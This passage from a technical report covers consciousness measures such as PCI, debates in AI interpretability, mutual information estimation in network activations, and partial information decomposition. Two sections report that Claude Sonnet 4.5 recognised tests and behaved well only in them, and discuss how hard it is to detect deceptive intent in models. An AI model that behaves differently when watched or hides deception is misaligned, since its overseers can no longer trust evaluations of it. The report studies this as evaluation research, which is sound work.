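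PCI can be low because the response to a pulse stays local or because many regions respond together. One of Casali's volunteers showed both patterns. While the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off responses in different regions at different times, and PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief response near the coil, and PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse in deep sleep activated much of the cortex, but many regions stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds. The resulting table of activity was easy to compress, so PCI was still low, at 0.23.

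The pulse also avoids a weakness of Lempel–Ziv complexity on ordinary recordings, where pure noise scores highly. Noise differs from one pulse to the next, so averaging the responses removes most of it.

### A cutoff from people whose state was known

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions with 52 people, 20 of whom had brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients show some purposeful behaviour, such as occasionally following an instruction. Patients with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed.

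| Group | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under midazolam, xenon or propofol | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recently emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

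The ranges for awake and unconscious healthy people are far apart. But the highest score among vegetative patients is only 0.01 below the lowest among minimally conscious patients, and Casali and colleagues said the index needed testing on a larger, independent group of patients.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set a cutoff for the index using 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured people who could communicate. A cutoff of 0.31 classified all of them correctly, partly because the researchers chose it to separate these same people.

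The 150 included people who had been dreaming or under ketamine. Someone under an anaesthetic dose of ketamine does not respond, but often reports vivid dreams afterwards. These cases show whether a measure tracks consciousness or only being awake and responsive.

Breyton and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 15 volunteers, five each under xenon, propofol and ketamine. Only the ketamine group reported experiences, and PCI correctly grouped them with people who were awake. Another measure, the number of distinct activity patterns in a resting EEG, separated anaesthesia from wakefulness almost perfectly but grouped four of the five ketamine volunteers with unconscious people. Without the ketamine group, the two measures would have looked about equally good.

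### Error rates in patients

Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same cutoff and kind of equipment. The two people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses, although one was Casarotto.

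| Study | Minimally conscious patients above the cutoff | Vegetative patients above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Casarotto and colleagues | 36 of 38 (95%) | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Sinitsyn and colleagues | 11 of 12 (92%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Across both studies, PCI missed 3 of 50 minimally conscious patients, or 6%. With so few patients, the true rate could be between about 1% and 17%.

Nobody knows PCI's false-alarm rate in patients. If every vegetative patient was unconscious, PCI was wrong about 13 of 54, or 24%. But some may have been conscious and unable to show it, and finding such patients is the main purpose of the test. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four high-scoring vegetative patients. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. They had no outcomes for low-scoring vegetative patients to compare with these.

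Low scores can also mislead. PCI was zero in 13 of Casarotto's 43 vegetative patients, meaning the pulse produced no significant response. Casali and colleagues warn that a pulse aimed at damaged cortex can give an inaccurate result, so a zero may reflect the injury at that spot.

*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) reports that PCI perfectly separated responsive from unresponsive patients in a group of 17. Every responsive patient scored higher than every unresponsive one, so some cutoff would have separated them. This is an easier test than using a cutoff fixed in advance. The earlier studies found many high-scoring vegetative patients, so this group may have been unusually clear-cut.

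*Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes one patient who seemed vegetative on other tests but whose response to the pulse suggested consciousness. A trial with a planned 120 intensive-care patients, listed in BiotechHunter's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, will compare PCI with the best result from behavioural examinations, EEG tasks and brain-imaging tasks. The main results are due in 2029. A patient like Fecchio's would still count as a false alarm in this comparison, because PCI would be judged against the tests it is supposed to improve on.

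### Why this success is not evidence about Φ in particular

None of these studies measured Φ, so any argument that PCI tracks it has to be indirect. One such argument is that PCI tracks consciousness and consciousness tracks Φ, so PCI must track Φ. This assumes that the theory is true, so anyone who argues this way cannot also use PCI's success as evidence for the theory. The conclusion would also be weak, because the studies mostly show that PCI falls on the right side of a threshold, and a measure can do that without following differences in Φ among people who are all awake.

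PCI's success also has a physiological explanation that does not involve Φ. In deep sleep, and in many vegetative patients, groups of cortical neurons alternate between activity and brief silence. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues describe how these silences disrupt the chain of responses to a pulse, which lowers PCI. The silences might also lower Φ, but no one can compute Φ for a brain to check.

Measures not derived from Φ have done about as well. In a system at thermodynamic equilibrium, spontaneous fluctuations determine how the system responds to a small push. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues fitted a model to each person's resting EEG and calculated how far the model departed from this rule. The size of the departure separated conscious from unconscious states perfectly in 15 anaesthetised volunteers, as PCI did. Among the 17 patients, a randomly chosen responsive patient showed a larger departure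 than a randomly chosen unresponsive one 98% of the time. Breyton and colleagues also found perfect separation with "fluidity", which reflects how much the pattern of correlations across the brain changes over time. The two studies probably used the same 15 volunteers, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Barrett and colleagues discuss a distinction, proposed in 2022, between two versions of integrated information theory. According to the strong version, consciousness is identical to the theory's mathematical quantities in every physical system. The weak version is only the claim that measures of integration and differentiation help explain consciousness in particular experimental settings. The weak version resembles an idea that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in the 1990s, before Φ existed.

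Both versions predict that PCI will fall when people lose consciousness. Barrett and colleagues think global neuronal workspace theory arguably fits the results as well. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Evidence favours one theory over another only if it was less likely under the other, so PCI's success gives little reason to prefer the strong version. Measures like PCI also reflect at most two of the six properties of experience from which the strong version derives its mathematics. Still, Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have invented PCI without integrated information theory.

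The versions differ in stranger cases. Under the strong version, the Φ of a grid of logic gates can grow without limit as the grid gets bigger, even if every gate is inactive. But a grid can't report whether it is conscious, so researchers have no known answer to compare with the prediction.

Why PCI works may not matter for an ordinary patient, but it would matter a great deal for a machine. A similar test might work on an artificial network if PCI works because it tracks Φ, and Φ tracks consciousness everywhere. But if PCI works because neurons in an unconscious cortex keep falling silent, a high score in a network without neurons would not be evidence of consciousness.

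### The disagreement in AI interpretability

Researchers who try to explain AI models from their internals disagree about a similar question. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, want to judge methods by "proxy tasks". These are tasks with checkable results, chosen to indicate progress towards a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. (A proxy task is a test of a method, whereas a proxy in this report's sense is a measure.) Their argument is roughly this:

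1. Researchers easily fool themselves when they judge methods by technical scores whose relation to the goal is unknown.
2. Some tasks have checkable results and are close enough to the goal that success on them should make people more confident of reaching it.
3. Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks is still far off, while partial understanding has already been useful.
4. Therefore, researchers should judge methods by their success on such tasks.

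Nanda and colleagues' main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers made the rewriting more accurate, but could not say how accurate it had to be or what a small remaining error meant. Nanda's team learned more from testing a practical prediction. They expected a simple classifier, or probe, built on a few of these features to perform better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

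Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter standard in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*:

1. Success on a task is usually compatible with several explanations of what is happening inside the model.
2. Some of these explanations imply that the method will fail on cases the task did not cover.
3. Success on the task does not by itself show which explanation is right.
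4. Therefore, success justifies trust in new cases only if the evidence rules out the explanations under which the method would fail there.

A probe may predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a harmful request. This establishes a correlation, but the activations might only reflect something else that causes the refusal. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the change influences refusal. They have not shown that these activations normally cause the model to refuse, or that the same change will work against new ways of tricking it.

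A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues suggests that researchers often blur these distinctions. Of the 186 claims it examined from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. That count depends on how one reads words like "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

Both sides cite the failure of sparse-autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data. Nanda and colleagues take it as evidence of the value of testing, because the technical scores had not revealed the problem. Joshi and colleagues argue that the original data did not determine which features would carry over, and that analysing this in advance would have made the failure predictable.

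Another of Nanda and colleagues' examples gives some support to the stricter standard. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This gave a strong reason not to trust the 0%, but the 8% couldn't be checked because the true rate outside tests remained unknown. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, which could make 8% too low. The subtraction could also have affected behaviour in other ways, since Joshi and colleagues note that one direction may mix several concepts. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, supports the pragmatic approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that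 a task had stopped tracking the goal.

PCI is some evidence against requiring a full causal explanation. The cutoff worked on new patients in another country although nobody had settled whether PCI tracks Φ, cortical silences or something else. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' view that different uses require different amounts of evidence. Clinicians can classify patients without deciding between two explanations that give the same answer for every patient. Requiring a full causal explanation matters when the candidate explanations give different answers and nobody can check the result.

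### Known answers about consciousness and about deception

PCI's developers had many cases in which they knew, independently of PCI, whether a person was conscious. They could ask people what they had experienced, and they could use sleep and drugs to change the same person's state. They could also study people who were conscious but unresponsive because they were dreaming or under ketamine. They then tested the cutoff on injured brains in minimally conscious patients, whose behaviour provided separate evidence of consciousness.

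A measure of deceptive intent in an AI model often lacks all of this. A false statement may be an honest mistake, so behaviour alone does not show whether the model meant to deceive. Asking the model does not settle it either, because a deceptive model may have a reason to deny deceiving, while a volunteer waking from ketamine has no obvious reason to deny having dreamed. Good behaviour is also a poor label for honesty if the model can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

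A perfect record is also weaker evidence when there are few known cases. If a detector with a fixed cutoff makes no errors in 150 independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 2%. With only five such cases, the same confidence level only puts the rate below 45%.

Researchers can create more known cases by training models to deceive, much as they build synthetic tests for other interpretability metrics. But deliberately trained deception may look different inside a model from deception that develops unintentionally. PCI's developers similarly had to extend results from anaesthetised volunteers to patients with damaged brains. Minimally conscious patients let them check whether PCI detects consciousness in a damaged brain, but not whether it correctly identifies unconsciousness. A similar check for deception would require models that had become deceptive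 without anyone intending it, and proof of the deception that is independent of the measure.

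## Estimating mutual information in network activations

Mutual information has kept the definition Claude Shannon gave it in 1948, whereas Φ has had several definitions and may not have a defined value for a brain. Researchers use mutual information to measure how much a layer's activations tell them about the network's input or the correct answer. Even with an agreed definition, they have to check in each case whether the quantity is finite and changes with what the network learns, and whether they have enough samples to estimate it.

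### Four ways to estimate it

The simplest method is binning, which divides each neuron's range into intervals, replaces each activation with the number of its interval, counts how often each combination of intervals occurs with each input, and computes the mutual information from the frequencies. Ten neurons with 30 intervals each have about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so in a wide layer nearly every sample can have a unique combination. The estimate is then close to the logarithm of the number of samples, whatever the network has learned.

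Nearest-neighbour methods have no fixed intervals. The best-known one, KSG, starts from N pairs (x, y). For each pair, one finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where two pairs are close only if both their x values and their y values are close. One then counts how many samples lie within that distance in x alone (n_x) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate is roughly

ln k + ln N − average of (ln n_x + ln n_y)

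With 1,000 samples and k = 5, two unrelated variables give counts of around 71, and the estimate is about zero. If x and y determine each other, samples that are close in x are also close in y, so both counts are about 5 and the estimate is a little over 5 nats. The method works poorly in high dimensions, where all the samples are about equally far apart.

Variational methods train a neural network, the critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, in which y comes from a different sample. A method called MINE looks for the critic that maximises

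average of T(x,y) over real pairs − ln( average of e^T(x,y) over shuffled pairs )

where T is the critic's score. With exact averages, this expression never exceeds the mutual information, and the best possible critic reaches it. With a finite sample there is no such guarantee. A few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and if the sample contains none of them, the estimate comes out too high.

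Generative methods model the data themselves. In a simple version proposed by McAllester and Stratos (2018) in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, one model predicts y without seeing x, another predicts y from x, and the estimate is the difference between their average prediction losses. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. A newer method, MINDE, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It compares the model's predictions about x with and without access to y, and adds up the squared differences over all noise levels. If y contains no information about x, an ideal model makes the same prediction both times and the estimate is zero.

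### Limits on what samples can show

InfoNCE, a widely used variational method, turns estimation into a matching game. Suppose a batch contains 1,024 real pairs. The critic scores each x against all 1,024 y values, and tries to give its real partner the highest score. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, derive the estimate, which is the average over the batch of

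ln( e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/1,024) × Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) )

The sum includes the real pair's own term, so the fraction can't exceed 1,024 and the estimate can't exceed ln 1,024, which is about 6.9 nats or 10 bits. If the true value is 50 nats, a perfect critic still gives 6.9, and doubling the batch adds only 0.7. This limit matters for language models. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 words and word fragments. If they were equally likely, an activation that identified the current one would have 10.8 nats of information about it.

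Other estimators have no such ceiling, but McAllester and Stratos proved a more general limit. It applies to any rule that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information, provided the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With at least 50 samples, the bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is. A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 33 nats. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take around 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

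The proof rests on the fact that small samples from very large collections look alike. If 1,000 random draws contain no repeats, the collection might have 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely values, but a collection of five million would also give no repeats about 90% of the time. The sample can't rule out the smaller collection, so it can't guarantee more entropy than the smaller collection has. Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed their entropy, so the same limit applies to it. (The result extends to continuous variables because one can approximate their mutual information as closely as one likes by binning.)

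Engineers can run a network on more inputs, but this doesn't help much because the theorem's limit grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. They can instead make assumptions about the distribution or accept an estimate that may be accurate but has no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos chose the second option for their own method.

### The dispute over compression

The best-known attempt to learn something about neural networks from mutual information began with a theory called the information bottleneck. According to this theory, a good internal representation T keeps whatever helps to predict the label Y and discards the rest of the input X. Formally, it minimises

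I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much input information is worth keeping for each unit of label information.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that networks approach this ideal on their own as they train. They trained small networks, with no more than 12 neurons in any layer, to answer a yes-or-no question about 12 binary inputs. They avoided sampling problems by using all 4,096 possible inputs. They divided each neuron's range into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more.

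Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second stage the compression phase. They attributed it to the randomness of training, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. They believed compression was largely why deep networks do well on new data.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and found the same two phases. They then switched to ReLU, a more common function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits showed the same difference between the two functions, even with a more sophisticated estimator.

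They explained the difference with a single neuron, which multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. With 30 bins, its binned information is roughly:

| Weight | Binned information, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |

When the weight is small, the activations fall into a few bins near zero. When it is very large, nearly all of them fall into the two end bins, so the binned activation carries little more than one bit of information. As the weights grow during training, the estimate rises and then falls. A ReLU neuron's activations have no upper limit, so its binned information keeps rising.

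Saxe and colleagues also found that compression still appeared when they used all the data for every update instead of random batches, so the randomness was not its main cause. Some networks did well on new data without compressing, and others compressed without doing well.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a more basic problem. A standard network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If the inputs are continuous and the activation function is something like tanh, activations recorded to unlimited precision identify the input to unlimited precision, so the mutual information between the two is infinite before, during and after training. With finitely many inputs, different inputs almost always give at least slightly different activations, so the mutual information equals the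 entropy of the input. For the 4,096 equally likely inputs in the original experiment, that is 12 bits throughout training, so the fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed was not a fall in mutual information. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates approached 12 bits.

But the binned estimates did track how closely the activations clustered. As a network learns to classify, inputs with the same label tend to produce activations that lie close together, so they share bins and the estimate falls. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed this by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron, during training and afterwards, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it change. In these noisy networks, the mutual information rose when the activations spread out and fell when they clustered, and the binned estimate moved with it. Clustering wasn't necessary for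 good performance, though. When they constrained the weights to prevent it, accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

So the binned estimate is a proxy for clustering, but not always a good one. In a larger network trained on handwritten digits, the estimate stayed at about 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training, even with only two bins per neuron. That is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of test images, so almost every image had its own combination of bins. The distances between activations still showed clustering.

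### The dispute since then

Few researchers now defend compression as a general law, but researchers still disagree about when it happens. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a 2021 review that leaned towards concluding that compression does not occur, and another 2021 study that found it consistently only in the output layer. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes the evidence as inconclusive and many earlier analyses as unreliable. It tests for compression in binary networks, whose activations have only two possible values, so the mutual information is finite without added noise or binning.

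Research on language models has revived the question. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) tracked three models through training. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, information about the output rose first and information about the input then fell, as the bottleneck theory predicts. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but did not approach optimal compression. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the residual connections in language models, which add each layer's input to its output, tend to inhibit compression.

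Goldfeld and colleagues' argument applies to these models too. If different texts always produce at least slightly different activations, the true mutual information between the input and the activations can't fall during training, so a measured fall must come from how the estimate treats activations that are nearly the same. Such a fall could still show something important about how the model organises text by similarity, but the result may depend on the scale at which the method counts two activations as similar. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) introduced a fast way to estimate the entropy of activations and applied it to models with up to 12 billion parameters. Faster estimation makes such studies practical but doesn't make the true mutual information informative.

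### Estimators tested on known answers

Where mutual information is finite, researchers can test estimators on data for which they know the true value. For two jointly normal variables, they can calculate it from the correlation, as in the two-node network earlier. They can then transform each variable in any reversible way, which makes the data look more complicated without changing the mutual information. They can also pair images by class. If two images share only the digit they show, and all ten digits are equally common, their mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

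Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested estimators in all these ways and found no overall winner:

| Family | Did well on | Did badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Data with few dimensions, where it was cheap and more accurate than variational methods | Raw images and lists of 512 activations, where it ran out of time |
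| Variational | Lists of 512 activations from a trained image network, with errors of at most 0.05 nats | High true values; one version was off by 2.3 nats on raw images when the truth was 5 |
| Generative (MINDE) | High true values in many dimensions, recovering about 100 of 128 nats in one test | Small samples, where it tended to overestimate; lists of 512 activations, where it failed numerically |

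The tests on activations are the closest to what interpretability researchers need, but they were fairly easy. The two lists of activations shared only the image's class, and the network that produced them had learned to recognise classes. Even so, the two nearest-neighbour methods gave very different results on lists of 16 activations. KSG was off by at most 0.01 nats, while WKL's error equalled the true value every time, the same error as always estimating zero.

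High mutual information is hard to estimate even when the formula is simple. A correlation of 0.999 corresponds to 3.1 nats and one of 0.9999 to 4.3, so an error of less than 0.001 in the correlation can change the estimate by more than a nat. Rare events can also make estimation harder, because they can contribute a lot of information while barely appearing in the sample.

The estimate of 100 out of 128 nats came from normally distributed data. Foresti and colleagues then reshaped each variable to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information at 128 nats, but the same method recovered only about 50. Someone who used it to compare two layers could conclude that one had twice as much information as the other when only the shape of their activations differed, so the estimates would not preserve even the rank order.

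### A procedure that can report failure

Most estimators return a number whether or not it is any good. Abdelaleem and colleagues designed a protocol to detect bad estimates, correct for sample size and provide a confidence interval. It has seven steps, which amount to the following:

1. Choose an estimator and a critic suited to the data. InfoNCE is a good start, but if the result is close to its ceiling, use a larger batch or another estimator.
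2. Check the estimate on held-out data as the critic trains. Find the point where the held-out estimate peaks, and use the estimate from the training data at that point. (The held-out estimate itself tends to be too low.)
3. Repeat this on halves of the data, thirds, and so on down to tenths.
4. Increase the number of dimensions in the critic's internal summaries of x and y until the estimate stops rising.
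5. Plot the estimates against the number of pieces. If they lie close to a straight line, extend it to zero pieces, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report that value with its interval. If they do not, report that the estimation failed.

The main test used pairs of 500-number lists with 4 bits of mutual information, all from ten hidden variables. With 256 pairs, the protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. With 16,384 pairs of the same kind, KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, and two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits. MINDE succeeded in the 2026 benchmark, but there it had 100,000 samples, and most of the variation in each list was relevant to the other. A generative method like MINDE has to model all the variation, including the part that the lists don't share.

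The protocol works only if the dependence between the variables is low-dimensional, as it was with ten hidden variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 500 hidden variables, the estimate was still far too low with about 100,000 samples. They argue that the number of samples needed to detect any dependence grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden variables, and a good estimate requires more.

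The checks can also miss errors. With 16,384 pairs instead of 256, the result in the main test was 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, which excludes the true value of 4. On one spiral-shaped dataset with a true value of 1.02 nats, the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04, although the estimates passed the straight-line test. A larger critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. The straight-line fit corrects for too little data but not for a critic that is too simple.

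For network activations, the protocol is best suited to estimating information about labels. A layer carries at most 2.3 nats about which of ten classes an input belongs to, and the dependence between layer and label may well be low-dimensional. In the cases that Goldfeld and colleagues describe, the information a deterministic layer carries about its whole input is constant or infinite, and no sampling protocol can make it informative.

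### Usable information

Another response is to change the target. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, ask how much a reader with limited abilities can learn about Y from X. One first chooses a family V of allowed prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible rule, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the difference is how much a linear probe of the activations improves on guessing from the overall label frequencies.

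Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is on. The two bits determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can't do better than guessing, so the usable information for that classifier is zero. If the network's next layer has a neuron that computes the exclusive-or of the two bits, the same kind of classifier can extract the full 1 bit from that layer. Mutual information can't increase like this, because processing data never adds information about the label. Unlike mutual information, usable information can therefore show that early layers make a fact easier for later ones to use.

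Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that holds with high probability and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, provided that the prediction losses are bounded and the family of rules isn't too rich. The number of samples needed doesn't have to grow exponentially with the amount of information, whereas it does for the guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information that McAllester and Stratos studied. Usable information can therefore be approximated with a high-probability bound in cases where mutual information can't.

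Usable information depends on the reader. In the example, the second layer has more usable information than the first for a linear reader, but the two layers have the same amount for a reader that can compute an exclusive-or. Reversible changes to the activations can raise or lower usable information, even though they don't change mutual information. Unlike mutual information, usable information is also not symmetric, since predicting Y from X may be easy when predicting X from Y is hard.

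Zero mutual information means that two variables are independent, but zero usable information means only that the chosen reader found nothing, as would happen with a well-encrypted message and a reader without the key. The later layers of a network are not linear, so they may use information that a linear probe can't extract.

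## Synergy and redundancy in language models

If two attention heads each give 1 bit of information about a model's next word, together they might give 1 bit, if it is the same bit, or 2 bits, if the bits are different. Another pair might give no information separately but 1 bit together, as when the answer is the exclusive-or of two bits. Most pairs of components probably mix these cases, and mutual information does not show the proportions.

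Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate them. It divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about an outcome Y into four parts:

- redundancy (R), which either source gives on its own
- unique information from X₁ (U₁)
- unique information from X₂ (U₂)
- synergy (S), which the sources give only when someone has both.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy and redundancy with two letters. A message is synergistic if one letter contains it in encrypted form and the other contains the key, and redundant if both letters contain it in plain text.

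Three equations connect the four parts to quantities that one can calculate from the probabilities:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

With three equations and four unknowns, there are infinitely many solutions. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

so the probabilities determine how much more synergy there is than redundancy, but not how much there is of either. To get a unique answer, someone has to add a definition of redundancy. A definition that gives one more bit of redundancy also gives one more bit of synergy. (Integrated synergy, one of the candidates for Φ described earlier, requires the same choice.)

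### Two coins and a record of both

In the standard example of the problem, the sources are two fair coins and the outcome is a record of both tosses. Each coin gives 1 bit of information about the record, and together they give 2 bits. Synergy minus redundancy is therefore zero, but the two quantities could both be 0 bits or both be 1 bit.

Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, I_min, takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each possible record, then averages over the records. Each coin always gives 1 bit, so redundancy is 1 bit, unique information is 0, and synergy is 1 bit. A simpler definition, minimum mutual information (MMI), takes the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y), which is also 1 bit.

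Critics soon objected that the coins give the same amount of information, but about different tosses. According to the review by Liardi and colleagues, 13 of the 19 published definitions are consistent with this objection, giving zero redundancy, zero synergy, and 1 bit unique to each coin.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) lists a definition that gives a third answer, based on which possibilities the sources rule out. If both coins landed heads, each coin on its own rules out the record "tails, tails". Ruling out that record raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3, which provides log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of information.

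| What counts as redundant | Redundancy | Unique to each coin | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount of information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same information | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruling out the same possibilities | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

More data cannot settle this, because we already know every probability exactly. The difficulty is in choosing the target, before anyone has estimated anything.

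The second answer relies on knowing that the record has two parts and which coin produced each. Relabeling the four possible records A, B, C and D would leave every probability unchanged, but the outcome itself would no longer show which part came from the first coin.

The choice of redundancy definition also affects what positive synergy means. Under MMI, synergy equals the joint information minus the information from the better source, so it is positive whenever two sources together give more information than the better one alone, even if they overlap heavily. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used MMI and probabilities from a language model to decompose the information that two premises in a student essay give about the claim they support. Synergy averaged 0.32 bits per token over 325 claims, and they concluded that the premises jointly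 gave more information than the sum of their separate contributions. But they also calculated the joint information minus that sum, which requires no definition of redundancy, and it averaged −0.34 and was positive for only 32% of the claims.

### Reasonable requirements that conflict

One could try to choose a definition by listing requirements, as Tegmark did for Φ. But Matthias and colleagues prove that no definition can meet all three of these:

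- None of the parts is ever negative.
- Redundancy about an outcome with two components equals the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known. This is called the chain rule.
- Relabelling the outcome changes nothing, and neither does listing its components in a different order.

Ordinary mutual information has all three properties, but redundancy cannot have all three. Another example with two coins shows why. In this one, the outcome records how the first coin landed and whether the two coins match.

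The second coin gives no information about how the first coin landed. Once we know how the first coin landed, that coin gives no further information about whether the two match. There is no redundancy in either case, so the total is 0 bits.

Now suppose we start with whether the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about that, so redundancy is zero. But once we know whether they match, either coin lets us work out how the first one landed, so this step adds 1 bit of redundancy, bringing the total for the same outcome to 1 bit.

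A second theorem shows that, for three or more sources, no definition can give the "same information" answer in the copy example for independent sources, avoid negative parts and be unaffected by relabelling. The sources in the proof are two independent random bits and their exclusive-or, and the outcome records all three. The outcome has only 2 bits of entropy, but each source gives 1 bit about it, so at least two sources must overlap. Yet any two of the sources are independent and determine the third, so the outcome is a relabelled copy of any pair. The "same information" answer then implies that no pair overlaps, which is a contradiction. The theorem strengthens an older result that needed more assumptions.

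A definition can meet this second set of requirements when there are only two sources. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) give an explicit two-source formula that they say meets every requirement on their list. According to the review, however, their measure can assign unique information to a source even when the two sources are identical. Lyu and colleagues also argue that the framework is inconsistent for more than three sources, and they propose measures of synergy that don't use it.

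The review checks all 19 definitions against 20 properties. The best satisfies 16 but is defined only for two sources, and the worst satisfies 5. Liardi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a definition to suit the application. They suggest that if the sources are two components of a system and the outcome is the components' joint next state, one might expect independent components to give only unique information. I_min and MMI, the two definitions used in the language model studies described below, both fail this requirement.

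### Adding time

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), developed by Mediano and colleagues, applies the same idea to a system that changes over time. It classifies information by how the components hold it now and how they hold it one step later. There are four categories at each step, which gives 16 combinations. For example, if one component copies its state to another while keeping it, information that was unique becomes redundant. Researchers who study language models have mostly used two of the 16, which I'll call persistent synergy (synergy that remains synergy) and persistent redundancy (redundancy that remains redundancy).

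ΦID also requires a definition of information that is redundant both now and later. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version based on MMI, which takes the smallest of the relevant mutual informations. The formula can be tested by hand on two lamps, A and B, that start in independent random states and never change. In this table, rows are present states, columns are future states, and entries are in bits. "A or B" means the smaller of the amounts for A and for B.

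| | A or B | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

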